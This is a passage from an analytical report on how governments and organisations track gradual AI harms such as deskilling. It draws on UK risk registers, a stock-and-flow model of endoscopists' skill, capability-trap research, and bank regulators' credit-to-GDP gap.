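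The scores cover written commitments, so a company may do more or less in practice than its score suggests. The benchmark is deliberately ambitious, and SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic has since published a new version of its framework, in February 2026. Because the frameworks deal with catastrophes, low scores are weak evidence of how companies handle lost skill. But if companies rarely set numerical thresholds for the risks they worry about most, they are unlikely to have set many for slower, less dramatic harms.

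### Acute and chronic risks in the UK

The British government instead keeps slow risks out of its main register and lists them separately. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country. All 89 risks in its 2023 edition were "acute", which the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register* defines as discrete events requiring an emergency response. "Chronic" risks are long-term challenges that gradually erode the economy, the community, people's way of life or national security. *Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) reported that AI was among the chronic risks removed from the register, along with climate change, organised crime and antimicrobial resistance.

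The Cabinet Office left chronic risks out of the register to make it more usable for people who prepare for emergencies, and because it thought such risks needed a separate process. This was sensible, since an ambulance service can rehearse for a flood but not for a slow change in the labour market.

AI can cause both sudden and gradual harm, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, pointed out in its *Response to the National Risk Register 2023*. For example, AI could make accidents and cyberattacks worse, but the register's acute risks didn't reflect this. Officials had classified AI by topic, so the register left out its sudden effects along with its gradual ones. CLTR also wanted the register to assign each risk to a department or team, with deadlines for action, and the government to assess chronic risks over 15 to 25 years.

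The separate list appeared two years later, in July 2025, as the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*. It names 26 chronic risks, from biodiversity loss to reliance on global supply chains, though officials held back their assessment of end-to-end encryption. They had decided that the "systemic and enduring nature" of chronic risks made the usual probabilistic assessments less effective. This was a judgement, as they published no comparison of the two approaches. The calculation for the endoscopy unit suggests that probabilities can work for a slow decline, but only with a measured quantity, a known trend and an agreed floor. We don't yet have these for AI's wider effects on society.

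Officials used three methods instead of scoring:

- They reviewed the evidence on each risk and had experts from government and universities challenge it.
- They developed possible futures from existing government scenarios, and held workshops where there were none.
- They mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

They also recommend a version of this for other organisations. A group picks several chronic risks, perhaps at random, and writes a scenario in which they combine. The group then works out the consequences after two to three years, three to five years, and five to twenty years. In one example, AI helps criminals design ransomware, so attacks increase. Firms try to hire more security staff, but can't find enough people with the right skills and remain exposed.

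The exercise deals well with two of the faults in ordinary registers, because it covers risks up to twenty years ahead and makes people consider them in combination. But a firm can't learn from a workshop whether its own skills shortage is getting worse.

### What the AI entry contains

The entry on AI is four pages long and covers bias, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, job losses and a possible arms race. The table compares it with how officials treat a risk in the 2026 National Risk Register.

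| | Acute risk in the register | AI entry in the Chronic Risks Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Description | A reasonable worst-case scenario | Current evidence and possible futures |
| Likelihood | A score from 1 to 5 | None |
| Impact | A score from 1 to 5 | Described in words |
| Owner | A lead government department | None named |
| Horizon | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | "Short-term" and "longer-term", without dates |
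| Indicator with a threshold | Not part of the scoring method | None |
| Review | Rolling updates to the classified assessment | No date for the entry; a new analysis before the end of this Parliament |

The most prominent number in the entry is the growth in the computing power that companies use to train AI models. This measures the technology and doesn't show how much harm anyone has suffered. Officials call monitoring AI's influence on employment "crucial", but they don't say who should do it or what result would require action.

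The entry mentions deskilling once, as a possible benefit, because some jobs "may become more accessible through deskilling of positions by AI". Deskilling here means that a job demands less skill, which can open it to more people. The entry doesn't discuss the separate harm of a doctor losing an ability that patients may still need.

Officials also note in the entry that automation could lower income tax revenue if fewer people work, but they treat this only as an effect on the tax base. Kulveit and colleagues see it as a step towards a state that no longer depends on its citizens. The government has therefore already recorded one part of the mechanism of gradual disempowerment, but has not given it an indicator or an owner.

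### The separate AI risk register

The government's third list is specifically about AI. In 2023 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set up a Central AI Risk Function, a team of policymakers and AI experts, to keep an AI risk register. Ministers have described the register in several written answers to Parliament. According to Clark (2024), it identifies individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helps the government reduce their "impact and likelihood". Bhatti (2024) said the team also finds owners for the risks across government. When an MP asked whether the department had a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register, Bhatti replied that the right plan depended on the nature of the risk.

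This register may come closer than the Chronic Risks Analysis to treating gradual harms properly, since it seems to have owners and some form of scoring. In an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament, the department promised to start publishing it in spring 2024, but later ministerial answers describe its scope without pointing to a published copy. Outsiders therefore can't easily check how it treats gradual harms, including whether it covers lost skill and what indicator reading would prompt action.

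In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026) answered that the government treated AI as a chronic risk and that the AI risk register already included such scenarios. Some of them could be as sudden as anything in the main register, so treating them as a chronic risk raises the same problem that CLTR identified in 2023.

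The owner has since changed as well. In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science department, and most of it joined the business department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). A risk that builds up over decades can easily outlast the department responsible for it, and a reorganisation is a likely time for measurements to stop.

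### Linking the two lists

The July 2026 edition of the National Risk Register has 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios, and AI is still on the list of chronic risks. According to *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (Cabinet Office, 2026), officials added seven risks, including "digital resilience failure", which draws on the worldwide IT outage of July 2024.

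More importantly for gradual harms, the UK Government now requires the owner of each acute risk to provide evidence, at every update, of how chronic risks appear in it and make it worse. This could help a great deal with the endoscopy software, because the department that owns "digital resilience failure" would have to ask whether hospitals could still work safely during an outage. As skill fell across 400 hospitals, they would be less able to do so each year. The requirement addresses the fault of treating rows as independent, which a threshold in a single row does not.

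It has two limits. An owner can provide only evidence that exists, so somebody still has to measure the doctors' skill. The link also depends on acute events, so it would miss a gradual loss of political influence that never worsened an emergency.

Officials have gone further with the loss of nature, another chronic risk. *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (Cabinet Office, 2026), a progress report, describes a three-year research programme on nature loss that will develop indicators and early warning systems. On the long-term effects of AI on jobs and social trust, the government promises only to "continue to explore the challenges".

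More recent plans for AI are mostly about incidents. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Narayan, announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, and on how organisations could report near misses (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). These are reasonable priorities for systems that can act on their own, but near misses are still events.

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* offers individual public bodies a workbook for recording risks and a dashboard for monitoring an AI system's risk profile. A hospital could record an unaided skill index alongside these, but only if it had already thought to measure unaided skill.

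### Climate disclosure and liability insurance

Companies that report on climate change already describe sudden and slow risks in one document. In 2017 an international task force on climate disclosure divided physical risks into acute ones, such as storms and floods, and chronic ones, such as rising seas and lasting heat. The reporting standard IFRS S2 later adopted the same division. Under this standard, companies also report how much of their business is vulnerable to physical risks and define the short, medium and long term. A similar report on AI could list software outages as an acute risk and loss of skill as a chronic one. Climate reporting is easier, however, because scientists already measure temperature and sea level, while a hospital would have to measure its doctors' skill itself.

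Liability insurers have dealt with a problem much like the one at the hospital's quarterly reviews. They pay for each "occurrence", but someone who breathes asbestos dust for ten years can't point to a single accident. The standard American policy therefore counts "continuous or repeated exposure to substantially the same general harmful conditions" as part of one occurrence. The hospital manager could likewise score all the quarterly losses together as one.

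This wording solved the problem of counting, but it didn't settle when the harm had happened. In asbestos cases, American courts disagreed about whether responsibility fell on the insurer at the time of exposure, the insurer at the time of diagnosis, or every insurer in between. The policies also cover only bodily injury and property damage, so lost skill would count only once it had hurt a patient, even if the hospital could have measured the decline years earlier.

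## Measuring stocks and flows

The hospital assumed that skill falls by 3 points a year when it estimated an 80% chance. The manager can use system dynamics, a modelling method from the 1950s, to work out what causes such a decline and how much unaided practice would stop it.

System dynamics starts from stocks and flows, as in the bathtub, and adds feedback and delay. Feedback means that a stock's level affects its own flows. It can be balancing, as when an overflow pipe drains a bath faster the higher the water rises, or reinforcing, as when unpaid interest makes a debt grow faster. A delay is the time between a change and its effect. People who turn a shower tap and feel no change for several seconds often turn it too far.

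### A model of the unit's skill

A simple model of the endoscopy unit has one stock and two flows:

dS/dt = g·u·(1 − S) − d·S

S is the doctors' average unaided skill on a scale from 0 to 1, so an index of 90 is 0.90. The share of examinations they do without AI is u, their learning rate is g and their forgetting rate is d. The left side is the change in skill per year. The first term on the right is the inflow, which grows with practice and shrinks as doctors have less left to learn. The second term is the outflow, the fixed proportion of skill lost each year as doctors forget or leave.

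Skill settles at the level where the two flows are equal:

S* = g·u / (g·u + d)

Suppose that g is 0.45 and d is 0.05 per year. Before the doctors get the software, u is 1 and skill settles at 0.45/0.50, or 0.90. Afterwards, they leave the software on for four examinations in five, so u is 0.2 and skill gradually falls towards 0.09/0.14, or about 0.64.

| Years since adoption | Index | Points gained per year | Points lost per year |
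|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 86.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 83.7 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 81.2 | 1.7 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 79.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 5 | 77.1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |

The index falls below 78 after about 4.5 years. If the hospital then switches the software off completely, the doctors need about 1.75 years to get back to 85. The decline is slow because years of earlier practice still count toward the index. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a similar model in which skill is a weighted record of recent unaided work, with older work counting for less.

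The delay also affects when the hospital has to act. If it needs a year to reorganise the doctors' schedules, it must start when the index is at about 80. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make the same point about any promise to retrain people once a problem appears. In their example, new training takes four periods to have an effect and people lose 10% of their capability in each period, so the organisation has to start with 1.37 times the capability it needs.

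The hospital's register row listed one session a week with the software off as the response, which in the model is too little to keep skill above the floor. If each doctor works five sessions a week, one session gives a u of 0.2, and skill falls to 64. Two sessions would hold it at 78.3, barely above the floor, and three at 84.4. A reviewer who checked only that the weekly session took place would wrongly conclude that the control was working.

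So far u has been fixed, but doctors may choose to work without the software less often as they lose skill. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) includes this reinforcing loop, in which reliance on AI erodes skill, which makes AI more attractive by comparison. Suppose the share of examinations that the unit's doctors do unaided falls by one percentage point for every point of skill lost. The index then reaches 78 after 3.7 years instead of 4.5. It also no longer levels off at 64, because unaided practice stops once the index falls to 70.

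### Why results with AI stay good

Suppose the index is the percentage of polyps a doctor finds unaided, the software marks 95% of polyps, and doctors always act on a correct mark. Suppose also that the doctor and the software miss polyps independently of each other.

| Index | Polyps missed per 1,000, software on | Polyps missed per 1,000, software off |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 5 | 100 |
| 78 | 11 | 220 |

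While the software works, the 12-point loss leads to six more missed polyps in every thousand, an increase that a single unit would struggle to notice. During an outage, it leads to 120 more.

Better software therefore gives a hospital less reason to pay for practice. In Gan and Gan's numerical illustration, an organisation with the best automated checker detects 99.3% of errors while the checker works, compared with 86.8% for one with the weakest. But the first organisation stops routine practice, and it detects only 21.5% of errors when its checker first fails, compared with 75.0% for the other. These figures come from a model in which the organisation foresees the loss of skill and decides that practice isn't worth the cost.

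*The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about managers. AI raises output immediately and erodes skill later, so even a manager who correctly predicts the erosion may still choose to adopt AI and end up with less productive workers than before. Managers who expect to leave before skills erode will use AI even more heavily. Output rises at first whether the deployment is good or bad in the long run, so a manager can't tell from early output figures which kind it is.

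### If the rates are wrong

Both rates in the unit's model are invented. The table shows how much the results depend on them when the index starts at 90 and u is 0.2.

| Learning rate g | Forgetting rate d | Index settles at | Time to reach 78 | Time back to 85 with the software off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 64 | 4.5 years | 1.75 years |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 64 | 2.2 years | 0.9 years |
| 0.225 | 0.025 | 64 | 9 years | 3.5 years |
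| 0.45 | 0.025 | 78.3 | Never | Not needed |
| 0.45 | 0.10 | 47 | 1.7 years | Never |

The ratio of g to d determines where skill settles, and their sizes determine how fast it gets there. The hospital can learn the ratio from its own history: if the index was steady at 90 before the software arrived, g must be nine times d, which rules out the last two rows. To learn the speed, the hospital has to test the doctors again. After one year, the index would be 86.6 in the first row, 83.7 in the second and 88.3 in the third, so the test has to be precise enough to separate readings a few points apart.

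The form of the equation matters just as much. Caosun and Aral use a single rate κ for learning and forgetting, and they make forgetting depend on how much people use AI. If a is the share of work done with AI and the highest possible skill is 1, their equation simplifies to:

dS/dt = κ·(1 − a − S)

A doctor who uses AI for 80% of examinations then ends up at 20% of full skill, compared with 64% in the unit's model. With their illustrative κ of 0.3, the unit would fall from 90 to below 78 in less than eight months. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) takes the same equation unchanged from Caosun and Aral, so it adds no independent support for the equation.

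Other modellers disagree about how people recover lost skill. In the unit's model, people with the least skill learn fastest. In *The enrichment paradox* (2026), people need some remaining skill to build on, so those who have lost nearly all of it recover very slowly or not at all, even without AI. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) includes a more hopeful version of its model, in which people also learn from what the AI produces, so their skill settles at a higher level.

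There are too few clinical studies to choose between these equations. The Polish drop within a few months would fit a fast equation like Caosun and Aral's, and the studies that found no lasting decline would fit very slow forgetting, or none. A hospital can use the model now to decide what to measure, but it shouldn't trust the model's dates until it has taken several measurements of its own.

### Capability traps

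Factories had a similar problem long before AI. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) asked why so many companies failed to benefit from improvement programmes that worked well elsewhere. They did more than a dozen case studies, in industries from semiconductors to recreational products, and built a model in which capability is a stock. Time spent on maintenance, training and improvement adds to the stock, and it erodes without regular attention.

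When output falls short, managers press people to work harder. People first give up breaks and work overtime, then skip maintenance and training. Output rises at once, because machines that miss a service don't break down the same day, but it falls short again once capability has eroded. Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better-before-worse". Managers then apply more pressure, which leaves people even less time for maintenance, and this reinforcing loop is called the capability trap.

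Managers also tend to draw the wrong lesson from the early gains. In one of Repenning and Sterman's examples, a team needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Pressure from the manager yields two hours of extra effort, and people find the other four by cutting time for training and improvement. The manager credits all six hours to the pressure and so overestimates its effect by a factor of three. When output later drops, the manager is likely to blame lazy workers, because the cuts that caused the drop happened months or years earlier.

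*Capability erosion dynamics* (Rahmandad and Repenning, 2016) found that managers can erode capability even while carefully learning from results. It compared two software organisations whose capabilities diverged despite similar settings. Rahmandad's earlier paper, *Dynamics of Platform-based Product Development*, seems to cover the same pair and drew on seventy interviews at a large IT company. One product had started well but ran into delays and quality problems, while the other kept coming out on time and in good condition. The explanation is an "adaptation trap", in which managers raise the workload a little, see more output and raise it again. The extra bug-fixing arrives only after customers have installed the software, and by then the managers have already overloaded the team.

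The endoscopy unit could make the same mistake. If the software makes examinations easier, the manager might book one more patient per session, see no drop in results and book another. The unaided session is slower, so it would be an obvious thing to cut.

These studies explain how a trap can form, but they don't measure how common traps are. Rahmandad chose the two products because their results differed so much, and the researchers built their simulations to account for cases they had already seen. *The Capability Trap* applies the idea to the American health care system and the fatal collapse of the I-35 bridge in Minneapolis, but it has the same limitation.

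### Guessing a stock from its flows

Managers often have better data on flows than on stocks. A hospital may know how many unaided examinations its doctors did last month but not how skilled they are at doing them. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) reports a series of experiments in which people were bad at working out stocks from flows.

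In one study, 173 graduate students, mostly at MIT, saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. All the students had taken calculus. About 95% correctly identified when the most people entered and when the most people left. Only 44% could tell when the most people were in the store, and 31% when the fewest were. Neither of these last two questions requires any calculation. The number of people inside rises as long as more are entering than leaving, so it peaks in minute 13, when the two lines cross. The most common mistake was to choose minute 8, when the store was filling fastest.

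Cronin and colleagues call this mistake the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a stock follows the same pattern as its flows. They then tried to get rid of it:

- A simpler problem with 12 minutes of data didn't significantly improve the answers, and neither did replacing the graph with a table or text.
- Undergraduates did no better when the same numbers described water in a bathtub or the distance between two cars.
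- Another group could leave an hour-long session early if they got everything right. Only 16% and 13% answered the two questions about the stock correctly on their first attempt, and a few still hadn't managed it when the hour was up.

The participants were students with little at stake, so experienced managers might do better with figures they know well. But the manager of the endoscopy unit could easily make the same error. Suppose that after three years the manager raises the share of unaided examinations from 20% to 30%. The monthly chart shows practice up by half, which could easily be taken to mean that skill is recovering. In the model, the index keeps falling, though it drops below 78 about a year later than it otherwise would. The manager could avoid the mistake by looking at a chart of the index itself.

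### Testing people without the AI

The direct way to measure people's skill is to test them without AI. Caosun and Aral recommend regular unassisted assessments, and note that researchers could also use outages as natural experiments. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares several years of records of people practicing with AI available to their results in evaluations that prohibited it. Results with and without AI can differ greatly. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI, but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access.

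A hospital would need to account for chance, which has a large effect on small samples. If a doctor normally finds adenomas in 28% of patients, the result from 100 unaided examinations has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points. A drop to 22%, as large as the one in the Polish study, could easily be due to chance. The hospital could combine the results of all its doctors, or have each of them look for polyps in the same recorded examinations, although a recording doesn't test how well a doctor handles the instrument. It should also check how results vary among doctors, because in one version of Caosun and Aral's model, experienced workers reach their full potential while novices lose all their skill, and an average would hide both.

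Aviation has long had this problem. In 2013 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, citing an increase in handling errors. Its training rule, *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*, also put more emphasis on manual skills. But according to Gan and Gan, government auditors found in 2016 that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots stayed proficient at manual flying, and was poorly placed to find out how often they did it. The FAA had been encouraging manual practice (the inflow) without a good measure of either that practice or pilots' manual skill (the stock).

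The FAA again encouraged manual flying in a 2017 safety alert, which Werfelman (2017) describes. In its current, non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the FAA asks that every pilot be "fully capable" of flying manually and that airlines identify suitable opportunities to practise on ordinary flights. Some evidence suggests that such practice helps. In a study of 126 airline pilots that Gan and Gan cite, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did, as one would expect if the benefit of old practice fades. Other research found that pilots who rely on automation keep their handling skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires, so testing handling alone would miss part of the decline.

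The rules for American nuclear reactor operators cover both the flow of practice and the stock of skill. To stay active, operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and they must pass an operating test every year. A hospital could copy this with a minimum number of unaided examinations and an annual test.

Hearing tests are a closer match, because noise damages hearing gradually and often without any accident. Under the American workplace noise rule, as published on eCFR, employers must test workers' hearing at least once a year if their exposure averages 85 decibels or more over eight hours. The employer compares each result with the worker's own baseline, and an average loss of 10 decibels across three frequencies counts as a significant shift. Because testing doesn't depend on anyone reporting an incident, it will eventually detect a loss of even one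 decibel a year.

According to OSHA's *1904.10*, a training presentation from the US workplace safety agency, a specialist may replace a worker's baseline with a later test if the hearing loss is persistent. This makes a further loss easier to spot, but a worker could lose 10 decibels twice without either comparison showing the full 20. A hospital that updates its baseline should therefore keep the first one on file. Employers may also adjust results for age, since people lose hearing as they get older even in quiet jobs. The hospital's equivalent would be a comparison with similar doctors who don't use the software, though there may be few left.

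### Measures for skill, dependence and human influence

The same approach could be extended to the other two gradual harms. The table proposes a stock, flows and a measure for each.

| Stock | Inflow | Outflow | Measure | Does it exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Unaided practice, training, skilled recruits | Forgetting, departures | Test results without AI | Yes for reactor operators and pilots; mostly in research for endoscopists |
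| Dependence | Work redesigned around AI, manual equipment scrapped, staff who have never worked without it | Drills, retraining, alternative suppliers | Time and money needed to restore safe service with the AI off | In part: organisations can time an outage or a drill, but there is no standard measure |
| Human influence | New rights and roles that institutions cannot ignore | Work and decisions handed over to AI | Workers' share of national income; share of public decisions that people can get reversed | The first exists but is indirect; the second does not |

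Dependence is a stock that people want to keep low, so the harm comes from its inflow. Skill and dependence can also change independently. A unit's doctors might still be excellent without the software, but if the hospital has doubled its bookings because of the software, switching it off would leave hundreds of patients without an appointment. The drill for the 400 hospitals would have to involve many of them at once, since a hospital that practises alone can still send urgent cases to its neighbours.

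Human influence is much harder to measure. The workers' share of income matters to Kulveit and colleagues' argument because it reflects how much the economy needs people, but it could lag behind a loss of influence. Officials and executives might follow AI recommendations for years while still drawing their salaries. Counting the decisions that people can get reversed would measure influence more directly, but a low count could also mean that the decisions were good and few people objected. Nor can anyone switch off AI across a whole economy, even briefly, to test how well people manage without it.

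### Skills worth losing

A falling index isn't always bad. People have given up many skills without regret, and *Brainrot* (2026), which otherwise warns about deskilling, accepts that calculators do little or no harm to adults who already know arithmetic. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) contrasts the thin evidence of deskilling from AI with a large body of research on earlier technologies that points the other way. Caosun and Aral also think some loss of skill is acceptable if the gains from AI are large and lasting enough. The skills most worth keeping are those people would need to notice when the AI was wrong or to manage without it if it failed.

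Practising with the software off may also harm patients. With the very good software assumed above, a doctor with an index of 90 misses 95 more polyps per thousand when it is off. Real software helps much less, but the hospital would still be giving some patients a worse examination so that others were safer during an outage. It might avoid this by having doctors search first and then showing them the software's marks before the examination ends. Examinations would take longer, but doctors would still get to practise, and the hospital could count what they had missed. Simulators are another option. Gan and Gan cite evidence that simulation with deliberate practice can beat traditional clinical training for specific skills, but hospitals would have to check for each task whether it covers the variety of real cases.

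### Gaming the test

People can also game an indicator once their pay or reputation depends on it. A hospital could assign its best doctors or its easiest patients to the unaided examinations. Doctors might rehearse the recorded cases, or concentrate harder than they would on an ordinary day. If they only concentrated harder, the test would still measure real ability, but it would overstate how well they would cope with an unexpected outage, particularly if inattention is the main problem.

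Repenning and Sterman saw that people can hide problems when managers use measurements to apply pressure. At one company, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone exaggerated their progress and hid known defects, hoping someone else's would be discovered first. A hospital could reduce this temptation by choosing the unaided sessions at random, having outsiders score the tests, and responding to poor results with more practice instead of punishment. If a national body published a ranking of all 400 hospitals, much of the temptation would probably return.

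## How financial regulators monitor the build-up of risk

Before 2008, supervisors examined banks one at a time, and most banks looked sound. A national health body would be in much the same position if it asked 400 hospitals for their risk registers and found them all reassuring. Major banks wrote down $1.3 trillion in losses between mid-2007 and the end of 2010, according to *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis, 2011). Regulators have since adopted measures of the slow build-up of risk, and can use them to require banks to act before anything has gone wrong.

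### Sound banks in a fragile system

A supervisor examining a single bank checks whether it has enough capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. This assessment usually treats other banks' behaviour as fixed. Suppose ten banks own the same kind of mortgage bond, and each plans to sell some if it needs cash. Each plan is sensible by itself, because one bank could sell without moving the price much. But if all ten sell in the same week, the price collapses, every bank takes a loss, and the losses force more sales.

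Macroprudential policy is the supervision of the financial system as a whole. It deals with two kinds of systemic risk (in the ordinary sense, not the EU AI Act's). One kind builds up over time, as households and firms borrow more during a boom. The other comes from the connections between firms at a given moment, because banks lend to one another, own the same assets or rely on the same supplier. Regulators need separate measures for each, because a country's total debt doesn't show which bank's failure could bring down another, and a map of who owes money to whom may look much the same at the start of a boom as at the end.

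### The volatility paradox

Supervisors also missed the build-up because the usual measures of risk were falling. Drehmann and colleagues calculated how much capital a bank would have needed since the early 1990s to hold a typical set of loans, under rules that tie capital to the estimated chance of default. The requirement reached its lowest point just before the 2007 crisis and then rose sharply.

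When markets are calm, borrowing looks safe, so banks borrow more, and the system becomes more fragile while measured risk stays low. The economists Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov named this pattern the volatility paradox. For example, a bank has $10 billion of capital and wants enough to cover the largest loss it expects in a bad year. If it expects to lose at most 5% of its assets, it can own $200 billion of them. After several calm years, it lowers its estimate to 2.5% and expands to $400 billion. By its own measure the bank is no riskier than before, but a 5% loss would now cost $20 billion, twice its capital.

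The same thing could happen in the endoscopy unit if the manager cancelled the weekly software-free session because there had been no outage for several years.

Bank losses are probably finance's closest equivalent to a hospital's count of incidents, and they were a poor warning. The Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), which explains an international rule adopted after the 2008 financial crisis, describes a comparison of several possible indicators. Losses are low in all good times, so regulators can't use them to tell a mild upswing from a dangerous boom. When Drehmann and colleagues tested a similar set of indicators, bank profits and losses were the worst predictors.

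### The credit-to-GDP gap

Regulators settled on the amount of debt instead. Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe had proposed the measure in 2002, five years before the crisis. It starts with the ratio of credit to GDP, which is everything that households and non-financial firms owe, as a percentage of what the country produces in a year. A ratio of 130% might be normal in one country and alarming in another, so the measure compares each country with its own past:

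gap = ratio − long-run trend

Statisticians estimate the trend with a method called the Hodrick–Prescott filter. If cₜ is the ratio in quarter t and μₜ is the trend, the filter chooses the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first part grows when the trend moves away from the data, and the second grows when the trend's slope changes. The number λ sets the weight of the second part. The Basel Committee uses 400,000, which makes the slope change very slowly. Each quarter's trend uses only the data up to that quarter, because a regulator wouldn't have later data at the time.

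The gap then feeds into a guide for the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital that banks must have during a boom. The guide is zero for gaps up to 2 percentage points and 2.5% for gaps of 10 or more. In between, it rises in a straight line:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 is halfway between 2 and 10, so the buffer is half of 2.5%, or 1.25%, of the bank's risk-weighted assets. Riskier loans count for more in that total. A bank with $200 billion of such assets would need another $2.5 billion of capital.

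The table applies the guide to the Basel Committee's figures for the UK, where a banking crisis began in the third quarter of 2007.

| Quarter | Credit as % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 Q3 | 118.9 | 119.8 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2005 Q3 | 130.5 | 126.1 | 4.4 | 0.75% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.5% |
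| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The Basel Committee's guide for setting capital buffers would have signalled a need for more capital from 2004, three years before the crisis, when there was no bank run or wave of losses to log. Banks get up to a year to raise the capital, so the Committee wanted the credit-to-GDP gap to cross the guide's lower threshold at least two to three years before a crisis. In the UK, the gap first reached 10 percentage points, the level for the full buffer, in the third quarter of 2006. With a year's notice, the last of the capital would have been due just as the crisis began.

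Once a crisis starts, regulators can release the buffer immediately so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. The credit-to-GDP gap is not useful for timing this release. In the UK, it kept rising until early 2009, after the crisis had begun, partly because GDP was shrinking. Drehmann and colleagues found that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, were a better sign that a crisis had begun, although they also gave many false signals.

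National regulators can set a different buffer from the one in the guide, but they have to explain the decision publicly. The ECB (2019) calls this "guided discretion". Having to explain makes it awkward for a regulator to ignore a rising number without comment, which the manager of an ordinary risk register can easily do.

### How well the gap has predicted crises

Drehmann and colleagues compared the credit-to-GDP gap with other indicators across 36 countries and 49 banking crises. Of the indicators that caught at least two thirds of the crises, the gap gave the fewest false alarms. Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann repeated the comparison with 30 crises in *Early warning indicators of banking crises* (2018). With the threshold set at 9 points, the gap gave a warning in the three years before 80% of those crises.

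Aldasoro and colleagues put the chance of a crisis after a warning at around 50%, not 80%, as a rule of thumb for all their indicators. The gap was also above 9 in roughly a fifth of the quarters that no crisis followed within three years. Some of these false alarms were early warnings, because the gap tends to cross the threshold five to seven years before a crisis. Regulators can make the warnings more reliable by also checking whether property prices have recently been far above trend.

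Thirty crises is a small sample, and many of them were part of the single worldwide crisis of 2007 and 2008. Researchers also chose the thresholds to fit past crises, which makes the results look better than they should. A fairer test sets the thresholds on older data and applies them to newer data. *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009) did this and found the indicators "fairly successful" in signalling the trouble that had just hit several banking systems, including the American one.

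Germany's crisis of 2007 was one of the misses. The country's gap averaged −11 in the year before, so the guide would have indicated no extra capital. The Basel Committee counts this among the crises that came from banks' exposures abroad. German households and firms hadn't borrowed unusually much, but German banks had put money into countries where borrowing was unusually high. The buffer partly allows for this, because each bank's requirement is an average of the buffers in all the countries where it lends, weighted by its lending in each. Germany also had a false alarm in the late 1990s, when its gap was high enough to indicate extra capital. No full crisis followed, although its banks came under severe strain soon afterwards.

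A national ratio can also hide a boom in one kind of lending. Under guidance from the BIS, the international bank for central banks, regulators can apply a buffer to a single sector, such as home loans.

### Unreliable in real time

Edge and Meisenzahl (2011) made a more basic criticism in *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time*. They recalculated the US credit-to-GDP gap from 63 successive versions of the data, to see what a regulator would have known each quarter, and compared the results with the gap calculated from all the data up to 2010. The revisions were about as large as the gap itself.

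Corrections to the credit and GDP figures explained little of the revision to the gap. Most of it came from the trend, which is hardest to estimate at the end of a series, where the regulator needs it. When debt jumps, nobody can yet tell whether it will stay at the new level or fall back, and later data will change the estimate of where the trend was. Edge and Meisenzahl tried several methods of estimating the trend. With every method, when the first estimate put the gap in the top tenth of its history, the later estimate agreed in at most 40% of cases.

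Acting on a false alarm can reduce lending. Edge and Meisenzahl examined late 2001 and mid-2003, when several methods would have called for a capital buffer that later data didn't support. If regulators had required two extra percentage points of capital and banks had wanted one more to be safe, American banks would have been short of about $59 billion in the first case and $67 billion in the second. Edge's earlier work estimated that banks cut loans by $1.86 for each dollar of capital they are missing. At that rate, they would have lent roughly $110 billion and $125 billion less while the economy was recovering from a recession.

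*The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* accepts that many criticisms of the gap have merit but argues that some misinterpret its purpose. The published success rates already come from trends that use only past data. If the gap as measured at the time tended to rise before crises, it was a useful warning, even if later data changed the estimated trend. This is a good reply to the charge that the gap is meaningless in real time, but it doesn't reduce the harm from false alarms.

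The elaborate filter may also be unnecessary. Lof and Jylhä (2019), in *Mind the Basel Gap*, showed that the gap is nearly equivalent to the change in the ratio over the previous 16 quarters. *Measuring the Credit Gap* concludes that five-year growth in the ratio predicts crises more reliably than the gap does.

### CoVaR and SRISK

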